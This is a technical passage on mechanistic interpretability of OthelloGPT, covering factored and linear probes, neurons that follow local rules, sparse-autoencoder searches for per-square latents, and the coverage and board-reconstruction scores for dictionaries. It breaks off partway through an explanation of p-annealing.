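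They borrowed a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for representing structured objects as vectors. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, and each state $c$ has a vector $f_c$ (Lee and colleagues call the states colours, including "empty"). Multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other gives a matrix that stands for the pair. The sum of these matrices over all squares represents the board:

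$$B = \sum_{s} r_s\, f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where $y(s)$ is the state of square $s$. $B$ is called the binding matrix. The probe learns a linear map $M$ that estimates $B$ from the activation $h$, and then scores every combination of square and state:

$$B = M(h), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

An invented board with two squares shows how the second step recovers the states. Let the squares have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let "mine" be (1, 1), "theirs" (1, −1) and "empty" (−1, 0). If the first square is mine and the second is empty, $B$ has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying by the first square's vector picks out the row (1, 1), which scores 2 for mine, 0 for theirs and −1 for empty. The second square's vector picks out (−1, 0), which scores 1 for empty and −1 for each of the others, so the highest score gives the correct state for both squares.

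Lee and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on OthelloGPT with 52-number vectors for squares and two-number vectors for states. The square vectors have 3,328 parameters (64 × 52), the state vectors have 6 (3 × 2), and the map $M$ has 53,248 (52 × 2 × 512), which makes 56,582 in total. The ordinary linear probes have 98,304 (192 × 512).

Most of that saving comes from dropping a redundant direction for each square, not from shared parts. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so three states need only two directions per square. Linear probes written that way would have 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the factored probe is just 14% smaller than that. Lee and colleagues show that with 64 numbers per square, their probe is just the linear probes rewritten.

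The 99% accuracy is not evidence for shared parts either. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square's current state. The vector for "D4 is mine" was unrelated to those for "D5 is mine" and "D4 is empty", yet the factored probe again reached 99%.

Two other comparisons are more informative. In the first, Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a general compression method, to shrink the linear probes to the size of the factored probe. Accuracy fell to 85%, and getting back to 99% took about one and a half times as many parameters. This comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, which was trained at its final size, whereas the compressed probes only approximated weights learned at full size.

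In the second comparison, around 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the learned square vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, but only 24% in the control with random vectors. Some of the geometry thus comes from the statistics of Othello positions, and the rest seems to come from the network.

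Lee and colleagues also used the factored probe to edit the network's representation of the board. To change a square's state, they replaced its term in $B$ with one for the new state and converted the difference into a change in the activation. The errors fell almost to zero, even when they edited several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear directions worked equally well, so the interventions do not show which description is closer to the network's own format. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes with squares and colours as separate parts.

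Under the factored description, each combination of square and state still has its own direction, which can be calculated from $M$, $r_s$ and $f_c$. It is therefore still reasonable to look for a dictionary latent for "D4 is mine". The dictionary would leave out how its latents relate to each other. The similarity of neighbouring squares could also cause problems in training, because overlapping directions make it easier for a sparse autoencoder to blend several squares into one latent.

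### Neurons that follow local rules

These probes all read the residual stream. The neurons that write to it provide evidence about the mechanism. Each layer of OthelloGPT has 2,048 of these neurons in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that many of these neurons follow rules about a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct if the new disc has trapped the two discs below it. But the neuron also fires in some positions where B4 or C4 is still "mine", and later layers have to correct the result. The rule applies only to this column, not to the same arrangement elsewhere.

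Other neurons, mostly in the later layers, respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one opposing disc and one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns. In three of the later layers, neurons that detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves. Switching off those in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so they normally lower the move's probability. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played.

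Their best guess was that the network computes the board with many independent rules of thumb, though they could not exclude a compact algorithm alongside them. A reader objected in the comments that any algorithm would look like this when run in parallel, since a program that loops over the board also performs many local checks, and a transformer has to do many of them at once. According to another comment, updating the board move by move could take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. The disagreement is about whether the rules count as an algorithm. Either way, the network handles many properties more complex than the state of one square.

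In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by training a decision tree for every MLP neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, which could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Each tree translates into a readable rule, for instance that a neuron fires if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine.

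When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. A finer test gave weaker results. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when it was legal through the pattern matching those neurons, and by 0.031 when it was legal through the other pattern.

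The abstract by Singh and colleagues reports a difference of 5 to 10 times, which depends on a stricter measure and a narrower set of squares. Without the squares nearest the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target cases and 0.76% of the control cases. Over all 60 squares, it stayed above 10% of its original value in 71% of the target cases. The neurons contribute to the corresponding prediction, but the network evidently has other ways to make it. They also cite work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local rules of this kind.

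A dictionary trained on this network could correctly contain a latent for "C0 is a legal move along this diagonal". Such a latent would score poorly against single squares. Its recall for "D1 is theirs", for example, would be low because it would fire on only a small share of the positions where that is true. The patterns and neuron rules could serve as a second list of features, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the squares because the interventions on them had much smaller effects.

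### Identical boards, different predictions

The results so far come from a network trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on about 112,000 championship games, where the players were trying to win. This network's most probable move was illegal in 5.17% of cases, and the best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of the squares.

Vafa and colleagues compared the two kinds of network with a test that needs no probe. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. For example, "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" produce identical boards with white to move, so a network that predicts legal moves from the board alone should accept the same replies after both. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the championship network failed this test, sometimes predicting a move after one opening and rejecting it after another that led to the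 same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

The training data may explain this. In random games, the right prediction depends only on the position, and the network was trained on 20 million such games. Champions avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games has little evidence that those moves are legal. It can also predict fairly well by recognising a familiar opening. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained language models on varying amounts of both kinds of data and also found that they predicted the next move well when the training set was large.

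Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can choose legal moves almost perfectly, and its board can be read almost perfectly from its activations, even when it has probably memorised patterns in its training sequences. Li and colleagues' figures for their championship network are well short of perfect, so they don't support quite so strong a claim. That network may do worse partly because it represents the board badly. Both cases have the same consequence for dictionaries. If a network distinguishes two move histories that lead to the same board, a latent for a particular opening may reflect something the network uses, and a missing latent for a square may reflect a weakness of the network. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the evidence for board squares in the random-game network applies to another Othello network without testing it again.

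### Board squares as a list of features

For the random-game network, the squares are a well-supported target. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the activations hold a second linear copy of the board, which a dictionary could have found instead. They trained a linear probe for each square after layer 5, removed the directions it used, and trained a new one. Accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 33%. Such a large drop is evidence against a second copy, but the exact figure is hard to interpret. It would be chance level if the three states were equally common, but in Nanda and colleagues' data, guessing each square's most likely state was right 61.8% of the time.

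A linear probe's success still doesn't guarantee one latent per fact. At every point in a game, 64 of the 192 facts are true, one for each square. A dictionary with a separate latent for every fact would need an L0 of at least 64, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A dictionary could use fewer latents by omitting the one for "empty" and treating a square as empty when neither of its other two latents is active. Alternatively, it could have one latent for "D4 is occupied" and another that separates mine from theirs. The state vectors that Lee and colleagues learned divide the three states along these two axes. Both schemes preserve the whole board, but some of the 192 facts would have no latent of their own.

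The list is also incomplete, since the network also represents flipped discs and patterns that make moves legal. A latent that matches no square may therefore be correct, and researchers should test it against these other properties before counting it as an error. A square that no latent matches is stronger evidence against a dictionary, if researchers have also looked for the square's state in combinations of latents. The first search matched single latents to only 9 of 180 facts about squares, but it did not establish how much of the board combinations of latents represented.

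## The search for one latent per Othello square

In 2024, Robert Huben tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find the state of each Othello square without labels. Probes had already shown that an Othello network represents these states linearly, so he could specify in advance what the autoencoder should find. He found matching latents for 9 of 180 properties. Commenters on his report disagreed about whether the autoencoder had failed or he had looked for the wrong things.

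### Nine properties out of 180

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT with the same eight layers and 512-dimensional residual stream as the original, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 6. They misclassified 10% of the squares, whereas the best probes on well-trained networks misclassify about 0.5%.

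Huben scored both probes and latents by AUROC. For "D4 is mine", the probe's score was its output for "mine" minus the average of its outputs for "theirs" and "empty". Of the 192 combinations of square and state, 180 had a probe with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 concerned the four central squares, which hold discs from the start. Huben also required an AUROC above 0.9 from the latents, a threshold he called semi-arbitrary. A latent that is either on or off and never fires wrongly has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half its recall, so it would have to fire on more than 80% of the positions where the property holds.

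The autoencoder had 1,024 latents and tied weights, so the encoder and decoder used the same directions. Huben trained it with the standard penalty on the sum of activations. On average, about 122 latents were active, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. He was satisfied with 122 because the squares alone would need 64 and the network presumably represents other things too. He did not measure how well the network predicted moves from the reconstruction.

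All nine successes were latents for an empty square. Among latents for occupied squares, the best reached 0.86 for a corner disc and 0.83 for a disc elsewhere. Empty squares and corner discs are both easy to work out from the list of moves. A square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played there, and a corner disc belongs to whoever played it because it can never change colour. The dictionary had no accurate latent for any property that depends on keeping track of flipped discs.

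Huben repeated the training ten times with different random starting weights and data orders. Across these runs, most of the successful latents were for the same parts of the board, the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre, where play begins. The only latents that distinguished the two players' discs with an AUROC above 0.9 were for corner squares.

He also looked for latents that indicate legal moves, the property the network has to predict. Several seemed to qualify, but some turned out to be latents for empty squares. A move is legal only on an empty square, and many empty squares are legal moves, so a latent for one property scores well on the other.

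Some latents that failed the test still had a clear meaning. One fired strongly when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when the five squares from E2 to E6 were. Huben found it by looking at the boards that activated it most strongly, but he could not check most of the 1,024 latents this way.

### Earlier layers and other sparsity rules

Commenters suggested training on earlier layers and untying the weights so the encoder could learn its own directions. Huben tried both. Layer 3 gave up to 30 matches, and untying the weights added a few more in layers 2 to 4. He revised his headline result to 33 of 180. The layer 3 matches were in the ring around the centre and along the edge of the board, with only one in the ring between them.

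Andrew Quaisley then varied the rule that makes the activations sparse. He used Huben's network after layer 3, with untied weights, and counted the properties that had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9:

| Sparsity rule | Properties matched, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 29 |
| Keep only the 85 largest activations (TopK) | 34 |
| Penalty on a smooth approximation to the number of active latents | 38 |
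| Keep the 70 largest activations and shrink the rest to at most 0.5 | 45 |

Three other rules gave counts between 21 and 43. The best rule matched only a quarter of the list. Quaisley chose the settings by educated guesses and reported the best run for each rule, so small differences in the table mean little. The result without any rule is more informative because it shows that sparsity helps separate the squares. The network and the layer stayed the same throughout, so the count also depends on the researcher's choice of rule and can't directly measure which features the network has.

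### Who chooses the list

Joseph Bloom, who had also trained autoencoders on OthelloGPT, argued that the experimenter does not choose the ontology, the set of concepts into which the network divides its inputs. A successful probe does not show that the network treats a property as a separate feature, or that a dictionary should give it a latent. Predicting the latents would require knowing the network's algorithm, which nobody could describe well at the time. Bloom thought "this move is legal" was the only property for which one could clearly expect a latent.

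He also objected to Huben's statement that current autoencoders may fail to find most of the interesting features in a language model. He thought the autoencoders had only failed to find what Huben expected. Huben reworded the statement.

Huben agreed that he could not choose the network's ontology, but thought this made the result more interesting. A network might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that is foreign to them. An autoencoder could then produce many interpretable latents and still miss the familiar set, and anyone who looked only at the dictionary would have no reason to suspect that something was missing. Huben offered OthelloGPT as one example where this seemed to happen, and said he would welcome a training method that fixed it.

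The two positions are largely compatible. Huben's warning requires only that the network represents the squares, and there is good evidence that it does, because editing the direction for a single square changes the predicted moves accordingly. Bloom's objection concerns what the low count implies about autoencoders. If the network also has features for patterns of several squares, a dictionary that finds those has not necessarily failed. Later work found many OthelloGPT neurons that respond to such patterns. However, the familiar and foreign concepts are unlikely to occupy separate parts of the activations. Singh and colleagues found no sign of a second linear copy of the board, so any other scheme that encodes the squares linearly probably uses the same directions.

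### Why sparsity can favour "A and B"

According to Bloom, an autoencoder might miss the squares even if the network represents each one separately, because the sparsity penalty can favour mixtures. The dictionary may learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B" instead of a single latent for feature A.

An invented example with two squares shows the effect. Let A be "C3 is mine" and B be "C4 is mine", and suppose that the network represents them along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. Another has three latents: "A without B" along (1, 0), "B without A" along (0, 1), and "A and B" along (0.71, 0.71). When both properties hold, the activation is (1, 1). The first dictionary needs two latents at strength 1, whereas the second needs only one, at strength √2, or 1.41. Both reconstruct every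 activation perfectly. Over 100 positions, the penalty compares them as follows:

| Position | Number of positions | Sum of activations, separate latents | Sum of activations, combination latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A only | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The combination latents reduce the penalty by 18% and the average number of active latents from 1.0 to 0.7. An ordinary encoder can compute them. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ as the two entries of the activation, the three latents are

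$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_A - x_B), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_B - x_A), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_A + x_B - 1)\big)$$

By Huben's criterion, this dictionary would contain neither square. A holds in 50 positions. The latent for "A and B" fires in 30 of them, and the latent for "A without B" fires in the other 20. Neither fires when A is false, so their AUROCs as detectors of A are 0.8 and 0.7. Together they show exactly when A holds, so the dictionary has lost no information about the square, even though no single latent carries all of it.

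How much combination latents reduce the penalty depends on how often the properties occur together. If A and B each held in 1% of positions, independently, the reduction would be only about 0.3%. In Othello, every square is always in one of three states, and neighbouring discs often have the same colour because a move flips whole lines. One commenter suggested that this could make the penalty smaller for representing a run of discs than for representing its squares separately, which would fit the latent for F2 to F6. Huben's dictionary had only 1,024 latents, too few for the 18,144 ways to choose two squares and a state for each, so common patterns would have an advantage.

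The example does not quite fit Huben's first autoencoder. With tied weights, a latent along (1, 0) responds equally to (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it can't switch off when B is present. The argument applies more directly to the untied versions, which still matched at most 45 properties.

### A weak network and a short training run

Huben acknowledged that the low count might simply reflect a poor network, since a noisy representation of the board would make the latents noisy too. He planned to repeat the experiment on the original network. But his probes had exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 on all 180 properties, so the activations contained enough information for the latents to meet the same standard.

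Andy Arditi reported in the comments that his group had already trained autoencoders on layer 6 of the original network, with several dictionary sizes and penalties, and had found extremely similar results. The group had not written up these results and gave no counts. Another commenter, who had trained dictionaries of 512 to 1,024 latents on the same network, also rarely found latents for single squares in the later layers. Such latents were more common in the middle layers, while the later layers had latents for a few neighbouring squares in particular states. Both reports are brief and informal, but they make it unlikely that the weak network was the main cause.

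The dictionary may have been undertrained. Huben used 52 positions from each of 100,000 games and went through them four times, for a total of about 21 million activations. One commenter judged from the reconstruction error that 10 or 100 times as much data would be reasonable. In 2026, Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries with eight times as many latents on 300 million activations.

### Latents for what each layer writes

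Around the same time, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a smaller Othello network with six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, whose predicted moves were legal 99.5% of the time. They decomposed the output of every attention layer and every MLP, rather than the residual stream, with 1,024 latents for each, so each latent describes only what that layer or MLP adds.

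The latents represented different things at different depths. In the first layer, many stood for the move just played, sometimes together with the direction in which it flipped discs. The middle layers had latents for the state of a square, such as "E2 is mine". The last attention layer had many for empty squares, and the last MLP had many for legal moves, which directly raised those moves' scores. This progression would help explain why Huben found more squares in layer 3 than in layer 6.

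He et al. concluded that dictionary learning finds every type of feature that probes had found. This is consistent with Huben's result, because one latent for "E2 is mine" is enough to establish the type, and He et al. did not count how many of the 192 properties had a latent. They also labelled each latent from the 2,048 inputs that activated it most, out of 1.2 million. Those inputs can show that a latent is nearly always right about a square when it is strongly active. They can't show how often it is inactive when the property holds, which is an error that Huben's test penalises.

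Their dictionaries were not very sparse either. About 75% of the latents almost never fired, leaving roughly 256 in use per dictionary. In the later MLPs, close to 128 of these, or about half, were active at once. He et al. attributed this to a sparsity penalty that was probably too small and to the game itself, since an Othello board has far more features present at once than a passage of text.

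Their main interest was in how latents in one layer produce latents in the next. Attention layers are easy to trace, because once the attention weights are given, the output is a sum of contributions from earlier latents. An MLP neuron is harder. It turns its input $z$ into $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ acts as a gate that depends on all the inputs together. He and colleagues kept the gate at its actual value and calculated the contribution of each earlier latent through the part that remains linear:

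$$\mathrm{ADC} = w\,W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}\,c\,d)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the earlier latent and $c$ its activation, $x$ is the whole input to the MLP, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's weights, $w$ is the encoder's weight vector for the latent under study, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As a check, they removed earlier latents one at a time and recorded the effect. For 180 activations of MLP latents, they compared the five most important contributors according to each method. The overlap, measured as shared items divided by all items on either list, averaged 0.68, or about four shared items out of five. The formula tends to miss latents that work by keeping a neuron inactive.

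One of the traced circuits produces a latent in the third attention layer that represents the states of six squares. White had just moved, and one attention head copied the label "mine" for one disc from white's previous turn, which was still correct. Another head took three discs labeled "mine" on black's turn and helped the latent represent them as "theirs". Information about the last two squares, one of which had just been flipped, came from the latest move. These three sources accounted for only a small part of the latent's activation, and most of the rest came from other latents with similar meanings.

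This latent combines squares in the way Bloom predicted, and the latent that supplied the last two squares is also a combination. The same network also has latents for single squares. He et al. traced these circuits on individual positions and did not claim that they describe the network in general.

### Counting latents layer by layer

In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the eight layers of their own OthelloGPT. For each of ten random seeds, they took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square, and counted how often each square appeared. Corner and edge squares appeared most often in the first layer. Central squares also became prominent in layers 2 and 4. They suggested that the later layers might reflect the frequent flips in the centre.

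These counts can't be compared with Huben's. A latent that never fires wrongly gets an AUROC of 0.7 with a recall of just 40%, so the "A and B" latent in the example above would qualify. Counting the most successful latents also doesn't show how many squares lack one. Du and colleagues concluded that autoencoders give more distinct features than linear probes, but they compared the counts with how closely individual MLP neurons align with the probes' directions, which is a quite different measure.

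They also searched for latents that indicate disc stability, a property nobody had tested before. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They labelled a disc as stable if it was in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior and surrounded by eight stable discs. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4, though the pattern varied between the two seeds they tried.

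The individual scores suggest that the latents may track something simpler than stability. The best latent in layer 2 scored 0.95 for a corner, where "stable" and "occupied" mean the same thing, and 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the next four squares along the edge. A latent for "this corner is occupied" would produce this decline, because under these labels stability spreads along the edge from the corners. Another latent, in layer 4, passed the threshold for 26 different squares. It may track how far the game has progressed, since stable discs only accumulate. Du and colleagues noted that the latents might reflect corner and edge configurations instead of stability.

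### Squares spread over several latents

Bloom had made his argument testable by predicting that small groups of latents would classify the squares well even where single latents did not. Huben agreed that someone should check. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence, although they were mainly studying illegal moves. They compared eight types of autoencoder for layer 5 of the original network, each with 8,192 latents, choosing versions with a similar L0, between 184 and 260. They measured board reconstruction, which rebuilds the board from every latent that predicts some square's state with at least 95% precision. Latents for combinations count towards this score, because the latent for "A and B" is always right about both squares and so would help to rebuild both.

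Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight types. Linear probes classified 99.4% of the squares correctly at the same layer, so the information was available to every dictionary. Some of the spread may come from differences in training, because five of the dictionaries were older and trained on raw activations, while the other three used rescaled activations. Still, the best type preserved most of the board in latents that are precise about individual squares, which was unexpected given Huben's count of 9 or 33. The score of 0.94 doesn't show whether the dictionary learned one latent per square or many latents for patterns, since either could produce it.

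## Scoring Othello dictionaries by coverage and board reconstruction

A dictionary can preserve a fact about an Othello board, such as "D4 is mine", in one latent or spread it over many, each standing for a pattern that includes D4. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues introduced two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is high only if single latents match single facts, but board reconstruction can be high in either case.

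Both scores use a list of board-state properties, which are functions that take a board and return 1 or 0. The Othello list has 128 properties, two for each of the 64 squares. One tests whether the square holds a disc of the player to move, and the other tests whether it holds an opposing disc. The list has no properties for empty squares. This makes the test harder, because all nine matches in Huben's first search were for empty squares.

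### How coverage works

Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest recorded value:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If latent $i$ has a maximum activation of 10, then at $t = 0.2$ it counts as on whenever its activation exceeds 2. Of the ten values of $t$ tested, from 0 to 0.9, the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

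Each latent is now a yes-or-no classifier, which they compared with every property $g$ on the list $\mathcal{G}$. For each property they kept the F1 score of the best latent and then took the average:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A dictionary with a perfect latent for every property would score 1.

The formula allows a separate threshold for each property, but the accompanying description uses a single threshold for the whole dictionary, as does the definition Cao and colleagues gave in 2026. This choice can change the coverage score. Suppose that two properties have best F1 scores of 0.8 and 0.5 at $t = 0$, and of 0.6 and 0.7 at $t = 0.2$. With separate thresholds, coverage is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. With a shared threshold, it is 0.65 at either setting.

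### How board reconstruction works

Huben had looked for latents that fire on nearly all positions where a property holds and on few others. Karvonen and colleagues no longer required a latent to fire on nearly all positions with the property. In the blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen explains that studies of chess players partly motivated this choice. Experts remember realistic positions very well but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares, and a network might do the same.

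The procedure has three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every property that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 95%. A latent can have several such properties or none.
2. On another 1,000 games, mark a property as true whenever at least one of its latents fires, and as false otherwise.
3. Compare the resulting board with the real one by F1 score, and average over positions.

In symbols, the prediction for property $g$ is

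$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some latent } i \text{ that is precise for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the score over the test positions $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \max_t F_1\big(P(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

where $b(x)$ is the real board. If the board has 20 discs, and the latents identify 18 of them correctly and add one that isn't there, precision is 18/19, recall is 18/20 and the F1 score is 0.92.

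Now suppose a property holds in 200 of 1,000 positions, and a latent fires in 100 positions, 98 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.98, its recall is 98/200 = 0.49, and its F1 score is about 0.65. Its precision meets the 95% requirement, so it helps rebuild the board. But if no other latent does better, the property contributes only 0.65 to the coverage average. If a second latent fires in 100 different positions, again with 98 correct, the two together find 196 of the 200 cases and fire wrongly in 4 positions. The rebuilt board then has an F1 score of 0.98 for this property, but coverage does not change because it uses only the best single latent for each property.

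Combining latents can also lower precision, because the 95% requirement applies to each latent separately and false alarms accumulate. If ten latents each fire in 20 positions, share the same 19 correct positions, and each have a different false alarm, the group is right in 19 positions and wrong in 10, a precision of 0.66. The rule also allows a board to show the same square as both "mine" and "theirs". Karvonen and colleagues stress that other ways of reading a board from the latents could give qualitatively different results.

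Both scores would be low in the extreme case of a dictionary that holds a separate latent for every activation it has seen. Each latent would have perfect precision for the position it memorised but recall close to zero, so coverage would be low. Board reconstruction would also be low, because most of the latents would never fire on the test games, where nearly all positions beyond the opening are new.

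### The Othello scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries on the original OthelloGPT, using the residual stream after the sixth of its eight layers. They also trained dictionaries on a copy of the network with random weights, and linear probes on the real one. The best scores were:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
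| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two figures in a row need not come from the same dictionary, since each is the best for its column.

The high board reconstruction score shows that the best dictionary represents nearly all of the board with latents that are precise about individual discs. Karvonen and colleagues interpreted the remaining gap between dictionaries and probes as a sign that dictionaries do not capture everything the network represents. Part of the gap could also come from the reconstruction rule, which ignores any latent with a precision below 95%, whereas a probe can combine weak evidence from the whole activation. Training a probe on the dictionary's reconstructed activation $\hat{x}$ would separate these explanations.

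Coverage is harder to interpret because nobody knows what a good value is. Karvonen acknowledges in his post that a dictionary that faithfully reproduces the network's representations might score well below 1, for instance if the network stores patterns.

Coverage also needs a baseline above 0, because a latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 for every property and a precision equal to the property's frequency. If a property holds in 20% of positions, the latent's F1 score is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33. Latents that carry no information about the board can therefore produce substantial coverage, but they can't pass the 95% requirement for board reconstruction. This helps explain why the random network did much better on coverage than on board reconstruction.

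After submitting the paper, Karvonen added another baseline by applying both scores directly to OthelloGPT's MLP neurons in the sixth layer. The neurons did surprisingly well on both coverage and board reconstruction, though dictionaries did better on reconstruction. This baseline is stricter than the one with random weights because it shows how much of the board one can read from single neurons without training a dictionary. The result fits the later discovery that many OthelloGPT neurons follow rules about a few squares.

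Karvonen also repeated the comparison at every layer, for the board and the legal moves. Board information rose and fell across layers in the same way for probes, dictionaries and neurons, which he took as evidence that the scores measure something real. He had chosen the dictionary settings for the sixth layer and reused them at the others, so the absolute scores there may be too low.

### A possible ceiling of 0.667

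Cao and colleagues reused the evaluation code in 2026 and reported that it does not compute Othello coverage as the paper defines it. They say the code sums the best F1 scores over 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares, and divides by 192. But it masks the empty squares, so those 64 properties add nothing to the sum. A perfect dictionary would then have a coverage of only 128/192 = 0.667. They left their own coverage figures uncorrected to keep them comparable with the earlier ones.

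The 2024 paper defines the Othello list as 8 × 8 × 2 properties and divides by the length of the list, so the maximum score is 1. This definition doesn't match the code as Cao and colleagues describe it, and the published scores could be based on either.

The probes' score of 0.99 is above the supposed ceiling, so it must follow the definition. The random network's score, however, fits a divisor of 192. An Othello board holds $k + 4$ discs after $k$ moves. Averaged over a game, that is about 34 discs on 64 squares, or 17 for each player, so a typical property on the list holds in about 27% of positions. A latent that always fires would have an F1 score of 0.42 for it. The average over all 128 properties would be slightly lower, roughly 0.4, because some squares fill much earlier than others. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 turns 0.4 into 0.27, the published score.

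This rough calculation doesn't prove that the code used 192, because the dictionaries for the random network may not have contained a latent that fires almost everywhere. But with a divisor of 128, the best of those dictionaries would have scored worse than a single latent that is always active.

If Cao and colleagues are right, the best dictionary's coverage should be 0.52 × 192/128 = 0.78, and the random network's should be about 0.4. The gap between the dictionary and the probes would shrink from 0.47 to 0.21. The board reconstruction score would not change, because it doesn't average over the list of properties.

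The correction would also change how we interpret the latents. An average of 0.52 suggests that most squares have no good latent of their own, whereas 0.78 suggests that a typical square has a fairly good but incomplete one. The higher average is still compatible with Huben's low count, because a latent with no false alarms and an F1 score of 0.78 has a recall of 0.64 and, if it is only on or off, an AUROC of 0.82, which is below his threshold of 0.9.

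Comparisons between Othello dictionaries are unaffected, since the same factor applies to all of them.

### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues developed the two scores partly to judge p-annealing, a new training method that addresses shrinkage. Shrinkage is a side effect of the standard penalty on the sum of activations, which is meant to reduce the number of active latents but also makes every active latent weaker than it should be. If a feature has strength $s$ and a latent points exactly along it, the loss is $(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$ for activation $a$, which is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.9.

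p-annealing replaces the sum of activations with the sum of their $p$-th powers:

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

Here $s$ is the training step. At $p = 1$ this is the standard penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, each active latent adds a cost close to 1 however strong it is, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. The following values compare a code that has one latent at strength 4 with a code that has two latents at strength 2:

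| $p$ | One latent at 4 | Two latents at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 2.30 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 2 |

The standard penalty does not distinguish between the codes, but a lower $p$ favours the one with fewer active latents.

The slope of the penalty shows why shrinkage also decreases. For an activation $f$, the slope is $p f^{p-1}$, which is 1 for every activation when $p = 1$. At $p = 0.2$ it is about 8 for an activation of 0.01 and about 0.07 for an activation of 4. Training therefore pushes weak activations to zero and barely shrinks strong ones.

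The same property makes a low $p$ risky at the start of training, when latents that might become useful are still weak. In early experiments, training with a fixed low $p$ tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2 by the end.

Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, because the powers of small activations grow as $p$ falls. To compensate, they adjusted $\lambda$ at every step:

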